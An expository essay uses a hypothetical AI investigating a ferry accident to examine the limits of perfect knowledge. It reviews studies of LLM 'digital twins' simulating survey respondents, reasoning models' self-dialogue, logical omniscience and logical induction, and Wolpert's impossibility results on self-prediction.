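Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two passengers rate their fear at 3 and 5. A simulation that answers 4 for both and one that answers 4 and 6 are each off by one point per passenger, but the second correctly identifies which passenger was more afraid.

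Peng and colleagues found five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too much like one another and like the base model. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer to those of models with only demographics than to those of the real people.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
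- Ideological bias: the twins were more likely than people to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, and they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and chose too logically, even when they were imitating people who didn't.

The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks. People's answers vary somewhat at random, which no model can match, so two sets of answers from the same model may be closer to each other than to a person's even if the model uses the personal data well. But richer data can reverse this pattern. In Park and colleagues' new results, simulations given demographics matched a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time and the real person only 61%. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and the simulation with no personal information 64%.

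Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions across their whole sample, including several related to those on Peng's list. Adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved seven of them but didn't reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports the same problem in tests of 16 well-known reasoning biases. The six models tested reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects that appeared in a human sample. In one test, the twins saw a number that tends to pull people's estimates towards it, then had to say how many countries Africa has. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. An AI could make the same mistake about the ferry captain by simulating a man who remembers the tide tables perfectly.

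### Right on average and wrong about the person

A model that predicts the average answer for everybody can look accurate if most people are close to the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how much of the accuracy in earlier studies comes from this. It splits each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If passengers' average willingness to sail again is 60 out of 100 and one passenger answers 20, her deviation is −40.

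They compared simulations from four datasets with a rule that gave everyone the average of other people's answers. The last column shows how much of the variation in people's deviations the simulations explained:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
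| Earlier survey of people from the same group, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments, specially trained model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer won every time. This is a demanding comparison, because finding the average requires surveying people, and an AI facing a question nobody had answered would have to estimate it. But it shows that a simulation can score above 70 while giving us very little information about the individual.

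Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable, so randomness does not explain most of what the simulations miss. They used data from 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable variation came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions. For example, someone who is cheerful about most things may hate boats. The language model recovered about a third of the general part but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

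In Peng and colleagues' studies, adding personal information helped only a little. The share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with none to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with each person's full record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. A standard statistical method explained 9.0% using the same records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the question. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model had not used.

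Further training on human answers made the spread of GPT-4.1's answers much more realistic, but the model then recovered even less of what was specific to each person and question. A simulation can therefore have the right proportions of frightened and calm passengers while being wrong about which passengers were frightened.

The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma asked models to predict people's answers to a personality test, giving them only the answers most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as giving them the full set. Ahn and colleagues' model likewise recovered far more of the question-specific part on questions about government policy than on most others.

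This may explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their survey asked about politics, religion and family, and the interviews and other survey answers covered related topics. The newer model probably helped too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, matched 69.0% of people's answers with the same personal data and no special training, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has yet tested the newest models on Peng and colleagues' questions with equally rich interviews, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the questions.

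### Uses for inaccurate simulations

A simulation that predicts individuals poorly can still be useful for estimating an average. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking only eight or ten people. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, this is about 18 percentage points. The harbour authority could use such an estimate to learn whether nearly everyone would accept a delay, but not whether slightly more or slightly less than half would.

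Simulations can also suggest which effects researchers should look for. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and their agents. Effects that were larger in people were generally larger in the agents, with a correlation of 0.92 for the agents that had interviews and survey answers. But those agents typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the agents' effect sizes would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. Five experiments are also too few to establish how reliably the agents rank effects by size.

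A simulated viewpoint can be useful even if it doesn't represent anyone. A detective may find a hole in her theory by imagining a sceptical colleague's objections, whether or not any real colleague would have raised them.

### Models that argue with themselves

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that some AI models improve their answers in a similar way. Reasoning models learn through trial and error to write out a long line of thought before answering. The paper compares two of them with conventional models, which learn mainly to follow instructions, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects.

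The reasoning models' written thoughts looked much more like conversations. DeepSeek-R1's contained questions followed by answers 35 percentage points more often than those of DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model with the same origin. The difference was 21 points for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciling conflicting views. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, so these differences aren't simply due to reasoning models writing more. The differences were even larger for the other reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

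To see whether this conversational behaviour helped, the researchers fitted a statistical model that divided the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy among several possible sources. The behaviour accounted for a little over 20% of the advantage, partly because it occurred alongside useful habits such as checking results and abandoning failed approaches. This estimate is based on correlations, so it doesn't show that removing the behaviour would reduce the advantage by a fifth.

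They also intervened in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, they found one that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 2. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

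This shows that the feature affects performance, but not that conversation is the reason. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying other random features, so most of the gain of nearly 28 points came from something particular to the surprise feature. The model also checked its results more often, but the researchers estimate that checking and similar habits explained only about a fifth of the improvement.

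Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also began to ask itself questions and raise objections more often, although it wasn't rewarded for this. Shifts of perspective became more common at first and then declined, and the model reconciled conflicting views only slightly more often than before.

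Another group of models was first trained on correct solutions written as dialogues, and a comparison group was trained on correct solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, the sample dialogue in the paper includes a false start and a correction, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer. If the other solutions follow this pattern, training on corrected mistakes may have helped the models, regardless of the number of voices.

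Most of the evidence about conversational behaviour also depends on another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted the questions, shifts and disagreements. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's (0.76 on average, where 1 is perfect). The researchers also tested whether it could separate the speakers in transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the names removed. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But when Gemini finds five perspectives in a text that one model wrote, there are no real speakers to check its answer against. Gemini was also instructed to count phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, though people say such things when they are thinking alone.

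The method's usefulness doesn't depend on settling this. An AI might find an error in its account of the collision by having an imaginary engineer argue with an imaginary lawyer, without learning anything about what the real captain or harbour master thinks.

A simulated group may also miss questions that nobody has raised for it. In *When Models Choose the Question*, Hong and Yoon (2026) ran 576 discussions in which models with contrasting values read a chapter of a philosophical novel for children and chose a question to discuss. The models began with varied questions, but after talking to one another they increasingly asked either/or questions, which made up 69% of the final choices. In the chapters analysed closely, the discussions also concentrated on issues the text had already named. All the participants were models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have considered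 a wider range of questions. But if an accident report mentioned the steering and the current, a panel of simulated experts might debate those two causes and never consider another.

### Which premises the results concern

Hong and Yoon's result bears on premise 1, that the AI can list all the viewpoints. A language model produces a few plausible viewpoints instead of the impossibly long list of every record, but these may not include the one that matters.

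If running a viewpoint means only reproducing someone's responses, the comparisons with real people bear on premise 2. Ahn and colleagues' work also bears on premise 3, because an AI that predicts the average passenger has not identified which possible passenger it is dealing with. In their data, the best predictor of a person's answer to a question was that person's earlier answer to the same question. None of the experiments tests premise 4 in its strong sense, which concerns phenomenal knowledge, because they compare only outward responses.

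Kim and colleagues' experiments concern premise 5, which says that the AI can draw all the consequences of what it has learned. Their arithmetic puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, but the models still failed on many. Arguing with itself may help an AI draw more of the consequences, but premise 5 requires it to draw them all.

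## Drawing the consequences: logical omniscience and its limits

An agent can have all the data about an event and still not know what follows from them. Suppose a recorder on the ferry logged the position of the rudder every second, but the manufacturer encrypted the log. The recorder has a public number, and anyone who knows its two prime factors can decode the log. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, but suppose this one is 1,591. The AI has the encrypted log, the public number and the decoding method. Together these determine every entry, so what the AI already knows logically determines whether the rudder stopped responding. But the AI doesn't know the answer until it finds the factors.

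Under Premise 5, the AI can draw all such consequences. Alan Turing described the assumption that when a mind is presented with a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He considered this assumption useful but false, and thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to it. It is part of the standard theories of both knowledge and probability, so neither can describe an AI that has the log but can't work out what follows from it.

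### How possible worlds make an agent omniscient

The usual formal model of knowledge goes back to work Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. It represents what an agent knows by the set of possible worlds the agent can't rule out. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains why logicians need these worlds. If a proposition were just its truth value, all true propositions would be interchangeable, and anyone who knew that 1 + 1 = 2 would also know what happened to the steering. Two propositions that are both true in the actual world can still differ in other worlds, so they are distinct in the model.

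Halpern and Pucella give the definition in its simplest form in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Kφ ("the agent knows φ") is true if and only if φ is true in every world in W′, the set of worlds the agent considers possible.

For example, suppose there are two yes/no questions, whether the pin in the steering gear sheared and whether the wheel went slack, which give four possible worlds. If the AI knows that a sheared pin always makes the wheel go slack, it can rule out the world with a sheared pin and a firm wheel. If it also knows that the wheel stayed firm, the only world left is one where the pin held, so the AI knows that the pin held.

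Logical omniscience follows from the definition in two steps:

1. Suppose the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ. Then both are true in every world in W′. Any world in which both are true is one in which ψ is true, so ψ is true throughout W′ and the agent knows ψ.
2. Suppose φ is a logical truth. Then φ is true in every possible world, including every world in W′, so the agent knows φ.

These steps also cover conclusions that need many premises. If q follows from p₁, p₂ and p₃, then "p₁ implies that p₂ implies that p₃ implies q" is a logical truth. The agent knows this truth by step 2, so if it also knows the three premises, it can apply step 1 three times to know q. Rathke's Monotonicity assumption, that an agent who knows an event also knows every event it implies, is the same property stated for sets of worlds.

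The model leaves out the work of checking the worlds. With twenty yes/no questions, the AI could test a conclusion by searching every combination of answers for one that fits its data but makes the conclusion false. With 400 questions, this search would exceed the physical limits on computation. Arithmetic is harder still, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. An AI that generated proofs forever would eventually prove each provable statement, but at any moment it would have proved only finitely many.

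### Certainty in every theorem

Probability theory is also poorly suited to an agent who hasn't finished thinking. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways of being uncertain about a machine's output. The output may depend on a coin toss we didn't see, which no amount of thought will reveal, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, which we could work out by thought alone but may not have done.

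Probability theory allows only uncertainty of the first kind. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so A implies it. An agent who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of B as of A. If B is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives B a probability of 0. Either way, the agent can't give B a probability of 1/10.

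Philosophers often defend the laws of probability with the Dutch book argument, which shows that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks these laws a set of bets that is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ellery Eells's 1990 objection that this standard is implausibly strict, because the bookmaker can win just by knowing a theorem that the customer doesn't. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found it even could sell someone a ticket that pays a dollar if it is odd. The customer would be certain to lose, though their only mistake would be not having computed the digit.

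Obeying the laws of probability also takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, but proving that two statements are equivalent can take a great deal of work. If two engineers described the same steering fault in very different terms, the AI might give their descriptions different probabilities until it worked out that they were equivalent. Estimates that an agent makes in limited time, which the statistician I.J. Good called "dynamic probabilities", can't obey the standard axioms.

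### Four repairs

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of changing the possible-worlds model so that an agent can fail to know a consequence of what it knows. Suppose that every possible world obeys arithmetic. Since 37 × 43 = 1,591, it is true in all of them that 37 divides 1,591, and the original model implies that the AI knows this before doing any division.

The syntactic approach lists, for each world, the statements that the agent knows there. If f isn't on the list, the AI doesn't know f. This describes the AI's state correctly, but Aaronson considers the solution vacuous because it can't explain how or why anyone knows anything.

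In the awareness approach, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of it. This explains well why someone who has never heard of division doesn't know that 37 divides 1,591, but it fits less well for an AI that is considering whether it does and hasn't yet done the calculation. A logician can still leave the statement out of the set of statements the AI is aware of, but then "aware" just means "has worked it out".

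The algorithmic approach gives the agent a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to each statement, and the agent knows the statements that get a "Yes". Suppose the AI's procedure can multiply any factors it receives, but searches for factors only by trying divisors up to 30. It answers "Yes" when asked whether 37 × 43 = 1,591. When asked whether 1,591 has any factors besides 1 and itself, it tries 2 to 30, finds none and answers "?". If it tried divisors up to 37, it would find that 37 is a factor and answer "Yes".

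Finally, an agent might consider some impossible worlds possible. The AI hasn't worked out that 37 divides 1,591, so W′ includes an impossible world in which it doesn't. Since f is not true in every world in W′, the AI doesn't know f. This is a natural description of how things look to the AI, but someone still has to decide which impossible worlds the AI has ruled out.

All four approaches are equally expressive if an agent is allowed to consider no real world possible. For any finite list of statements, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements. With impossible worlds, one world is enough, in which everything on the list is true and nothing else is. With awareness, the agent considers no worlds at all, so every statement is trivially true in all of them, and her knowledge depends entirely on her awareness. The drawback of this flexibility is that none of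 the usual laws of knowledge holds in every such model.

The approaches differ once an agent has to consider at least one real world possible. A syntactic list can still contain both "the pin sheared" and "the pin did not shear". The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches rule this out, because both statements would have to be true in a real world. These two approaches also differ on self-knowledge. With impossible worlds, an agent who knows that she knows the factors must know them. She might not know them under the awareness approach, because she might be aware of the factors in the world she is considering but not in the world she is in.

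Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, develop the idea that people can be ignorant because they lack a concept. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could know that England was able to avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to "p, and either q or not q", since the added part is always true. But it seems odd to say that William knew the second statement, which is partly about nuclear war.

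Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore assign each statement a topic, built up from the topics of its parts. An agent is ignorant whether φ if she doesn't grasp φ's topic, or if φ is true in some worlds compatible with what she knows and false in others. This gives the right result for William, and for an AI that has no concept of a steering pin. But it doesn't help with the log, because an agent is still logically omniscient within the topics she grasps. The AI grasps numbers and division, and f is true in every world, so under this definition the AI isn't ignorant whether 37 divides 1,591.

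Another approach limits how far agents can reason about one another. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, give each agent a maximum depth. "The captain knows the time" has depth 1, and "the harbour master knows that the captain knows the time" has depth 2. They apply this to a well-known puzzle in which k children have mud on their foreheads and each child can see every forehead except her own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if she is muddy. If only one child is muddy, she sees that everyone else is clean and answers at once. If two are muddy, each realises from the other's silence that she must be muddy too. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child who solves the puzzle needs a depth of at least k − 1.

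An AI with every child's viewpoint would immediately see who was muddy. But to predict when the children would answer, it would have to reason through the same levels or already know the general rule. Having all the viewpoints therefore makes some questions easy, but it doesn't reveal what each observer will infer about the others.

### Having the data and knowing the answer

Of the four repairs, only the algorithmic one connects what an agent knows to what it can compute. Aaronson argues that computational complexity, the study of how much more work a problem takes as it gets larger, can explain much of the difference between having data and knowing an answer.

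His main example, taken from Stalnaker, uses the number on our ferry's recorder. Most people can check whether 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3². Far fewer could name the prime factors of 1,591. But the same fact answers both questions. Stalnaker's puzzle is whether someone who can answer only the first question knows the factors.

Aaronson replies that knowing something of this kind mostly means knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone who knows how to multiply can multiply any two numbers, and the school method takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers. The fastest factoring method known when Aaronson wrote in 2011 takes a number of steps that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n, leaving out constants. So a person can know an efficient way to multiply without knowing an efficient way to factor.

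If the recorder's number were the product of two 300-digit primes, the AI could check the right factors with about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Finding them by trying every possible divisor in turn would take at least 10²⁹⁹ attempts. Better methods need far fewer steps, but no known method is efficient on an ordinary computer for arbitrarily large numbers. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently.

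Aaronson argues that knowing how to do things need not lead back to omniscience, even if an agent who knows two methods can combine them. He uses a 1965 result of Alan Cobham's. Cobham started with simple operations such as addition and multiplication and added rules for combining them, including feeding the output of one procedure into another and repeating a procedure a limited number of times. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An agent could therefore know every method that follows from these rules and still be unable to answer some questions efficiently.

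*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) gives another reason for considering families of questions. For any single yes/no question, either a trivial program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is perfect, so limits on computation matter only when the same method has to answer many questions.

Aaronson raises three difficulties for his own proposal. First, an agent may be able to run a good algorithm without knowing that it solves the problem at hand, so the proposal leaves a problem about knowledge of algorithms. Second, every question belongs to many families of questions, some easier than others. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors besides 1 and itself, but 432,150 is easy because it ends in 0, and 1,591 is easy for someone who notices that it equals 40² − 3². Third, results about how the number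 of steps grows with the size of a problem don't strictly apply to a problem of fixed size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is impractical but still a fixed number. Aaronson says that such results are usually a good guide in practice, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience.

Parts of the argument also depend on conjectures. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers efficiently. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show this, because factoring is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP. The difficulty of drawing conclusions from hundreds of yes/no statements does depend on whether P equals NP, because an efficient general method would exist if they were equal. But mathematicians have proved that some problems have no efficient method, such as working out perfect play in chess generalised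 to boards of any size. Someone who knows the rules has all the data, but no polynomial-time method can find the best move in every position.

This is enough to reject premise 5 as a claim about everything that follows from the AI's data. But the consequences the AI needs may still be easy to draw. Subtracting the captain's clock reading from the harbour master's takes almost no work, and the log would be easy to decode if the manufacturer supplied the factors.

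### Prices for unproved statements

An AI that can't yet prove a statement may still need to estimate how likely it is to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues, who were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in AI safety, proposed a way to do this by treating probabilities as prices in a market. They replaced the strict Dutch book standard with the weaker requirement that nobody should be able to make unlimited profits from the market by an efficient method. The method has five parts:

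1. Each statement has shares that are worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on day n means that the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 0.3 that day.
2. A slow deductive process adds proved theorems to a growing list. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Each day, traders see the prices and place orders to buy or sell at those prices. An efficiently computable trader has to work out its strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n.
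4. On each day, the value of a trader's holdings is calculated for every assignment of true and false that elementary logic can't yet rule out from the list of theorems. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader's possible losses grow until the theorem appears on the list. After that, every share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. This exploits the market, so a logical inductor would have to raise the price.

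A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list shows that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but neither has a proof. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost $5. At least one set of ten will be worth $10, so the trader gains at least $5. The trader could repeat this for as long as the market kept offering these prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. Traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it searches for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

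### A digit of π that nobody has computed

Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 7. The statement is short, but no known method can find the digit in time polynomial in n. If the digits are hard to predict and 7 occurs about as often as any other digit, the price should be about 10 cents. The n-th digit would be a poor example because known methods can calculate it in time polynomial in n, so a trader could calculate it on day n.

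If the price were often 20 cents, a trader could sell shares at that price and pay out a dollar on each one only if the digit turned out to be 7. Over 1,000 settled bets, the trader would collect $200 and pay out about $100. If the price were often 5 cents, the trader could buy 1,000 shares for $50 and collect about $100. In both cases the average profit per bet stays positive, so the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

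The trader also has to limit its risk. If it kept selling shares before it knew the results, its possible losses would grow without bound, since every unknown digit might be a 7. It could avoid this by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next.

MacFie's approach leads to the same probability. He proposes to judge methods by their average score over many questions. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If one digit in ten is a 7, always answering 0.1 scores an average of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Always answering 0 scores 0.10, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

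These arguments depend on the digits being hard to predict. Nobody has proved that they are, or even that 7 makes up a tenth of π's digits in the long run. If an efficient trader could find a pattern, a logical inductor would eventually learn it too, and its prices would move away from 10 cents.

### What holds in the limit and what holds tomorrow

Each statement's price settles towards a fixed value, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. In the limit, every theorem has a price of $1, every statement that the axioms refute has a price of $0, and all the prices together obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience about the consequences of its axioms.

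A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it has proofs. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs but always prints 0, 1 or 2. For each input n, the statement "this program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write down and slow to prove. A trader could profit by buying these statements whenever they were cheap, so the price on day n of the statement about input n must approach $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G.H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

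Although a logical inductor approaches certainty about every consequence of its axioms, it doesn't approach certainty about every truth. Kurt Gödel suggested that for each n there is probably a digit other than 0 between the n-th and n²-th digits of π, and that the probability of this general claim approaches 1 as one checks larger n. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, for instance when it would exceed 0.999. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, a logical inductor's price for it settles strictly between 0 and $1. So if Gödel's claim were true but the axioms couldn't decide it, its price would never approach $1, however many cases the logical inductor had confirmed. No other algorithm could fully remove this limitation, because no computable method can both be consistent in the limit and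 become certain of every general statement whose instances are all true.

The criterion also guarantees very little at any particular time. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still satisfy the criterion, which rules out only unlimited profits. The cautious π trader also shows how slow learning can be. If digit N is settled on day N, a bet made on day 10 concerns digit 1,024 and is settled on day 1,024. The next bet concerns digit 2¹⁰²⁴ and is settled on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Other traders could learn faster, for instance by keeping several small bets open at once, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on the speed of learning are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

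*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the theory as a partial solution. ARCHES adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources could achieve, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task would take. So the AI can't use the theory to work out how far to trust its estimate of the rudder's position tomorrow morning. The algorithm also doesn't select statements for relevance, so it might spend the night assigning probabilities to statements that have nothing to do with ferries.

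### Learning to choose without knowing every consequence

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. It considers an agent that faces an endless series of choices and has hypotheses that recommend options and predict their rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that accurately predict high rewards. Agents with limited computing power can meet this standard.

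Suppose that each day the agent can take either 20 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average of 40 cents, but the tickets pay only about 10 on average. Another recommends the cash, predicts 20 cents and is always right. The agent learns to take the cash without computing the digits. However, the guarantee again covers a long series of decisions, and an agent still testing a bad hypothesis may choose badly on any particular day.

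*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* makes an older proposal, which defines the best agent as the program that does as well as possible with its machine's computing resources. The limit matters because a chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If an AI must decide before the first sailing, the best program might phone the manufacturer for the factors instead of spending the night looking for them.

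## An agent that must include itself in the simulation

In the morning the AI must order the ferry to sail or stay, and that order is part of the event the AI is supposed to know everything about. According to premise 6, the AI can include itself in its simulation, so it can learn what it will do the same way it learned what the captain did.

### The contrary agent

Suppose a harbour official who dislikes being predictable decides whether a ferry sails. The AI has to hand him a note predicting "sail" or "stay", and he reads it and orders the opposite. The AI can know exactly how he responds to each note and still be unable to write a true one.

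The official's behaviour is easy to predict for anyone who keeps the prediction from him. If the AI hands him a note that says "sail", it can correctly write "stay" in its own log. But an AI that predicts its own order may have no way to keep the prediction from itself. If it consults its prediction before it acts, and is programmed to do the opposite, every prediction it makes about its order will be wrong.

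Few engineers would write such a program. But an AI that always did what it predicted would have a different problem, because either prediction would come true if the AI made it. It would keep the ferry in port if it predicted "stay" and send it out if it predicted "sail", so it could not use accuracy to choose between them.

A prediction can also affect its subject without defeating itself. Suppose the AI publishes a forecast of f passengers, and people avoid crowded boats, so that 300 − f/2 of them turn up. A forecast of 100 would bring 250 people, but a forecast of 200 would bring 200. The AI can find this number by solving f = 300 − f/2. No accurate prediction exists for the contrary official, because the note allows only two answers and he always chooses the one it doesn't predict.

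### Wolpert's inference devices

The contrary official illustrates a general limit that the physicist David Wolpert set out in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He restated it more simply in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- the setup X(u), which specifies what question the device considers in history u and how it is configured;
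- the conclusion Y(u), which is the device's answer, yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be anything that varies between histories, such as the state of the steering pin. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the device answers yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ. Here is a minimal example, adapted from Wolpert's:

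| History | Setup | Answer | Pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | sheared |
| b | 2 | no | sheared |
| c | 1 | no | held |

In setup 1, the device correctly answers "Did the pin shear?" in both histories where that setup occurs. In setup 2, it correctly answers no to "Did the pin hold?", because that setup occurs only in a history where the pin sheared. So by Wolpert's definition the device infers the state of the pin, although in setup 2 it would give the right answer without looking at anything. Wolpert acknowledges that even accidental success counts under his definition. This makes his negative results stronger, since a device that fails by this standard would also fail by a stricter one.

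The first result is that every device has something it can't infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" It would then have to answer yes exactly when its answer was no, which is impossible.

The proof requires only that the device can give either answer and can handle a question about each value of Γ. The second requirement matters more, because the device could correctly answer "Is your answer yes?" by always saying yes, and fails only on "Is your answer no?" The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum physics or limits on computing power. It applies even if the device answers after the event, or if somebody has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand.

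Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think an intelligence could know the whole future. Laplace could reply that his intelligence wasn't part of the universe it calculated. That reply doesn't work for the AI at the harbour, because its answers are events in the world. But the theorem concerns what a device can correctly answer, which may be less than it understands. A person asked "Is your answer to this question no?" can explain why neither yes nor no would be right.

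Under the theorem, a second AI might still predict the first one's answers, even though the first can't, because for any single Γ there is some possible device that infers it. But the two AIs together also count as a device, and that device can't infer its own answer, so adding a second AI doesn't produce a complete predictor.

Wolpert's second result is about two devices that try to infer each other. He calls them distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other:

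1. If device 1 infers device 2, it has a setup x₁ in which its answer always equals device 2's.
2. If device 2 infers device 1, it has a setup x₂ in which its answer is always the opposite of device 1's.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both x₁ and x₂. In that history, the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

So if the harbour's AI and an insurer's AI each claim to predict the other's answers however the two are set up, at least one of them is wrong. Step 3 depends on distinguishability. If a single switch instead sets up both machines, so that they always agree when it is in one position and always disagree when it is in the other, each machine can infer the other.

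### A self-simulation that finishes late

None of this prevents a computer from simulating itself. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that such a simulation can finish, even though it seems to require simulating a computer that runs a simulation containing a computer, and so on. He assumes that a program can calculate how the universe changes over time, and that the universe contains a computer that can run any program and extend its memory as needed. Under these assumptions, for any future moment, there is a program that takes the present state of everything outside the computer and eventually prints the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the computer. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, by which, roughly, one can write a program that works with its own complete text.

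The computer always finishes after the moment it simulates. Suppose it had computed the state of the universe at six o'clock by six o'clock. At six, its memory would contain a full description of itself and everything outside it. This description would be longer than the memory's contents, so the memory could not contain it.

In Wolpert's example, the computer stores the initial data, does nothing but count until the chosen moment, and then calculates what has happened outside in the meantime. Its own state at that moment is easy to work out because it was only counting. This satisfies the theorem, but it isn't foresight, because the computer calculates the outcome only after it has happened.

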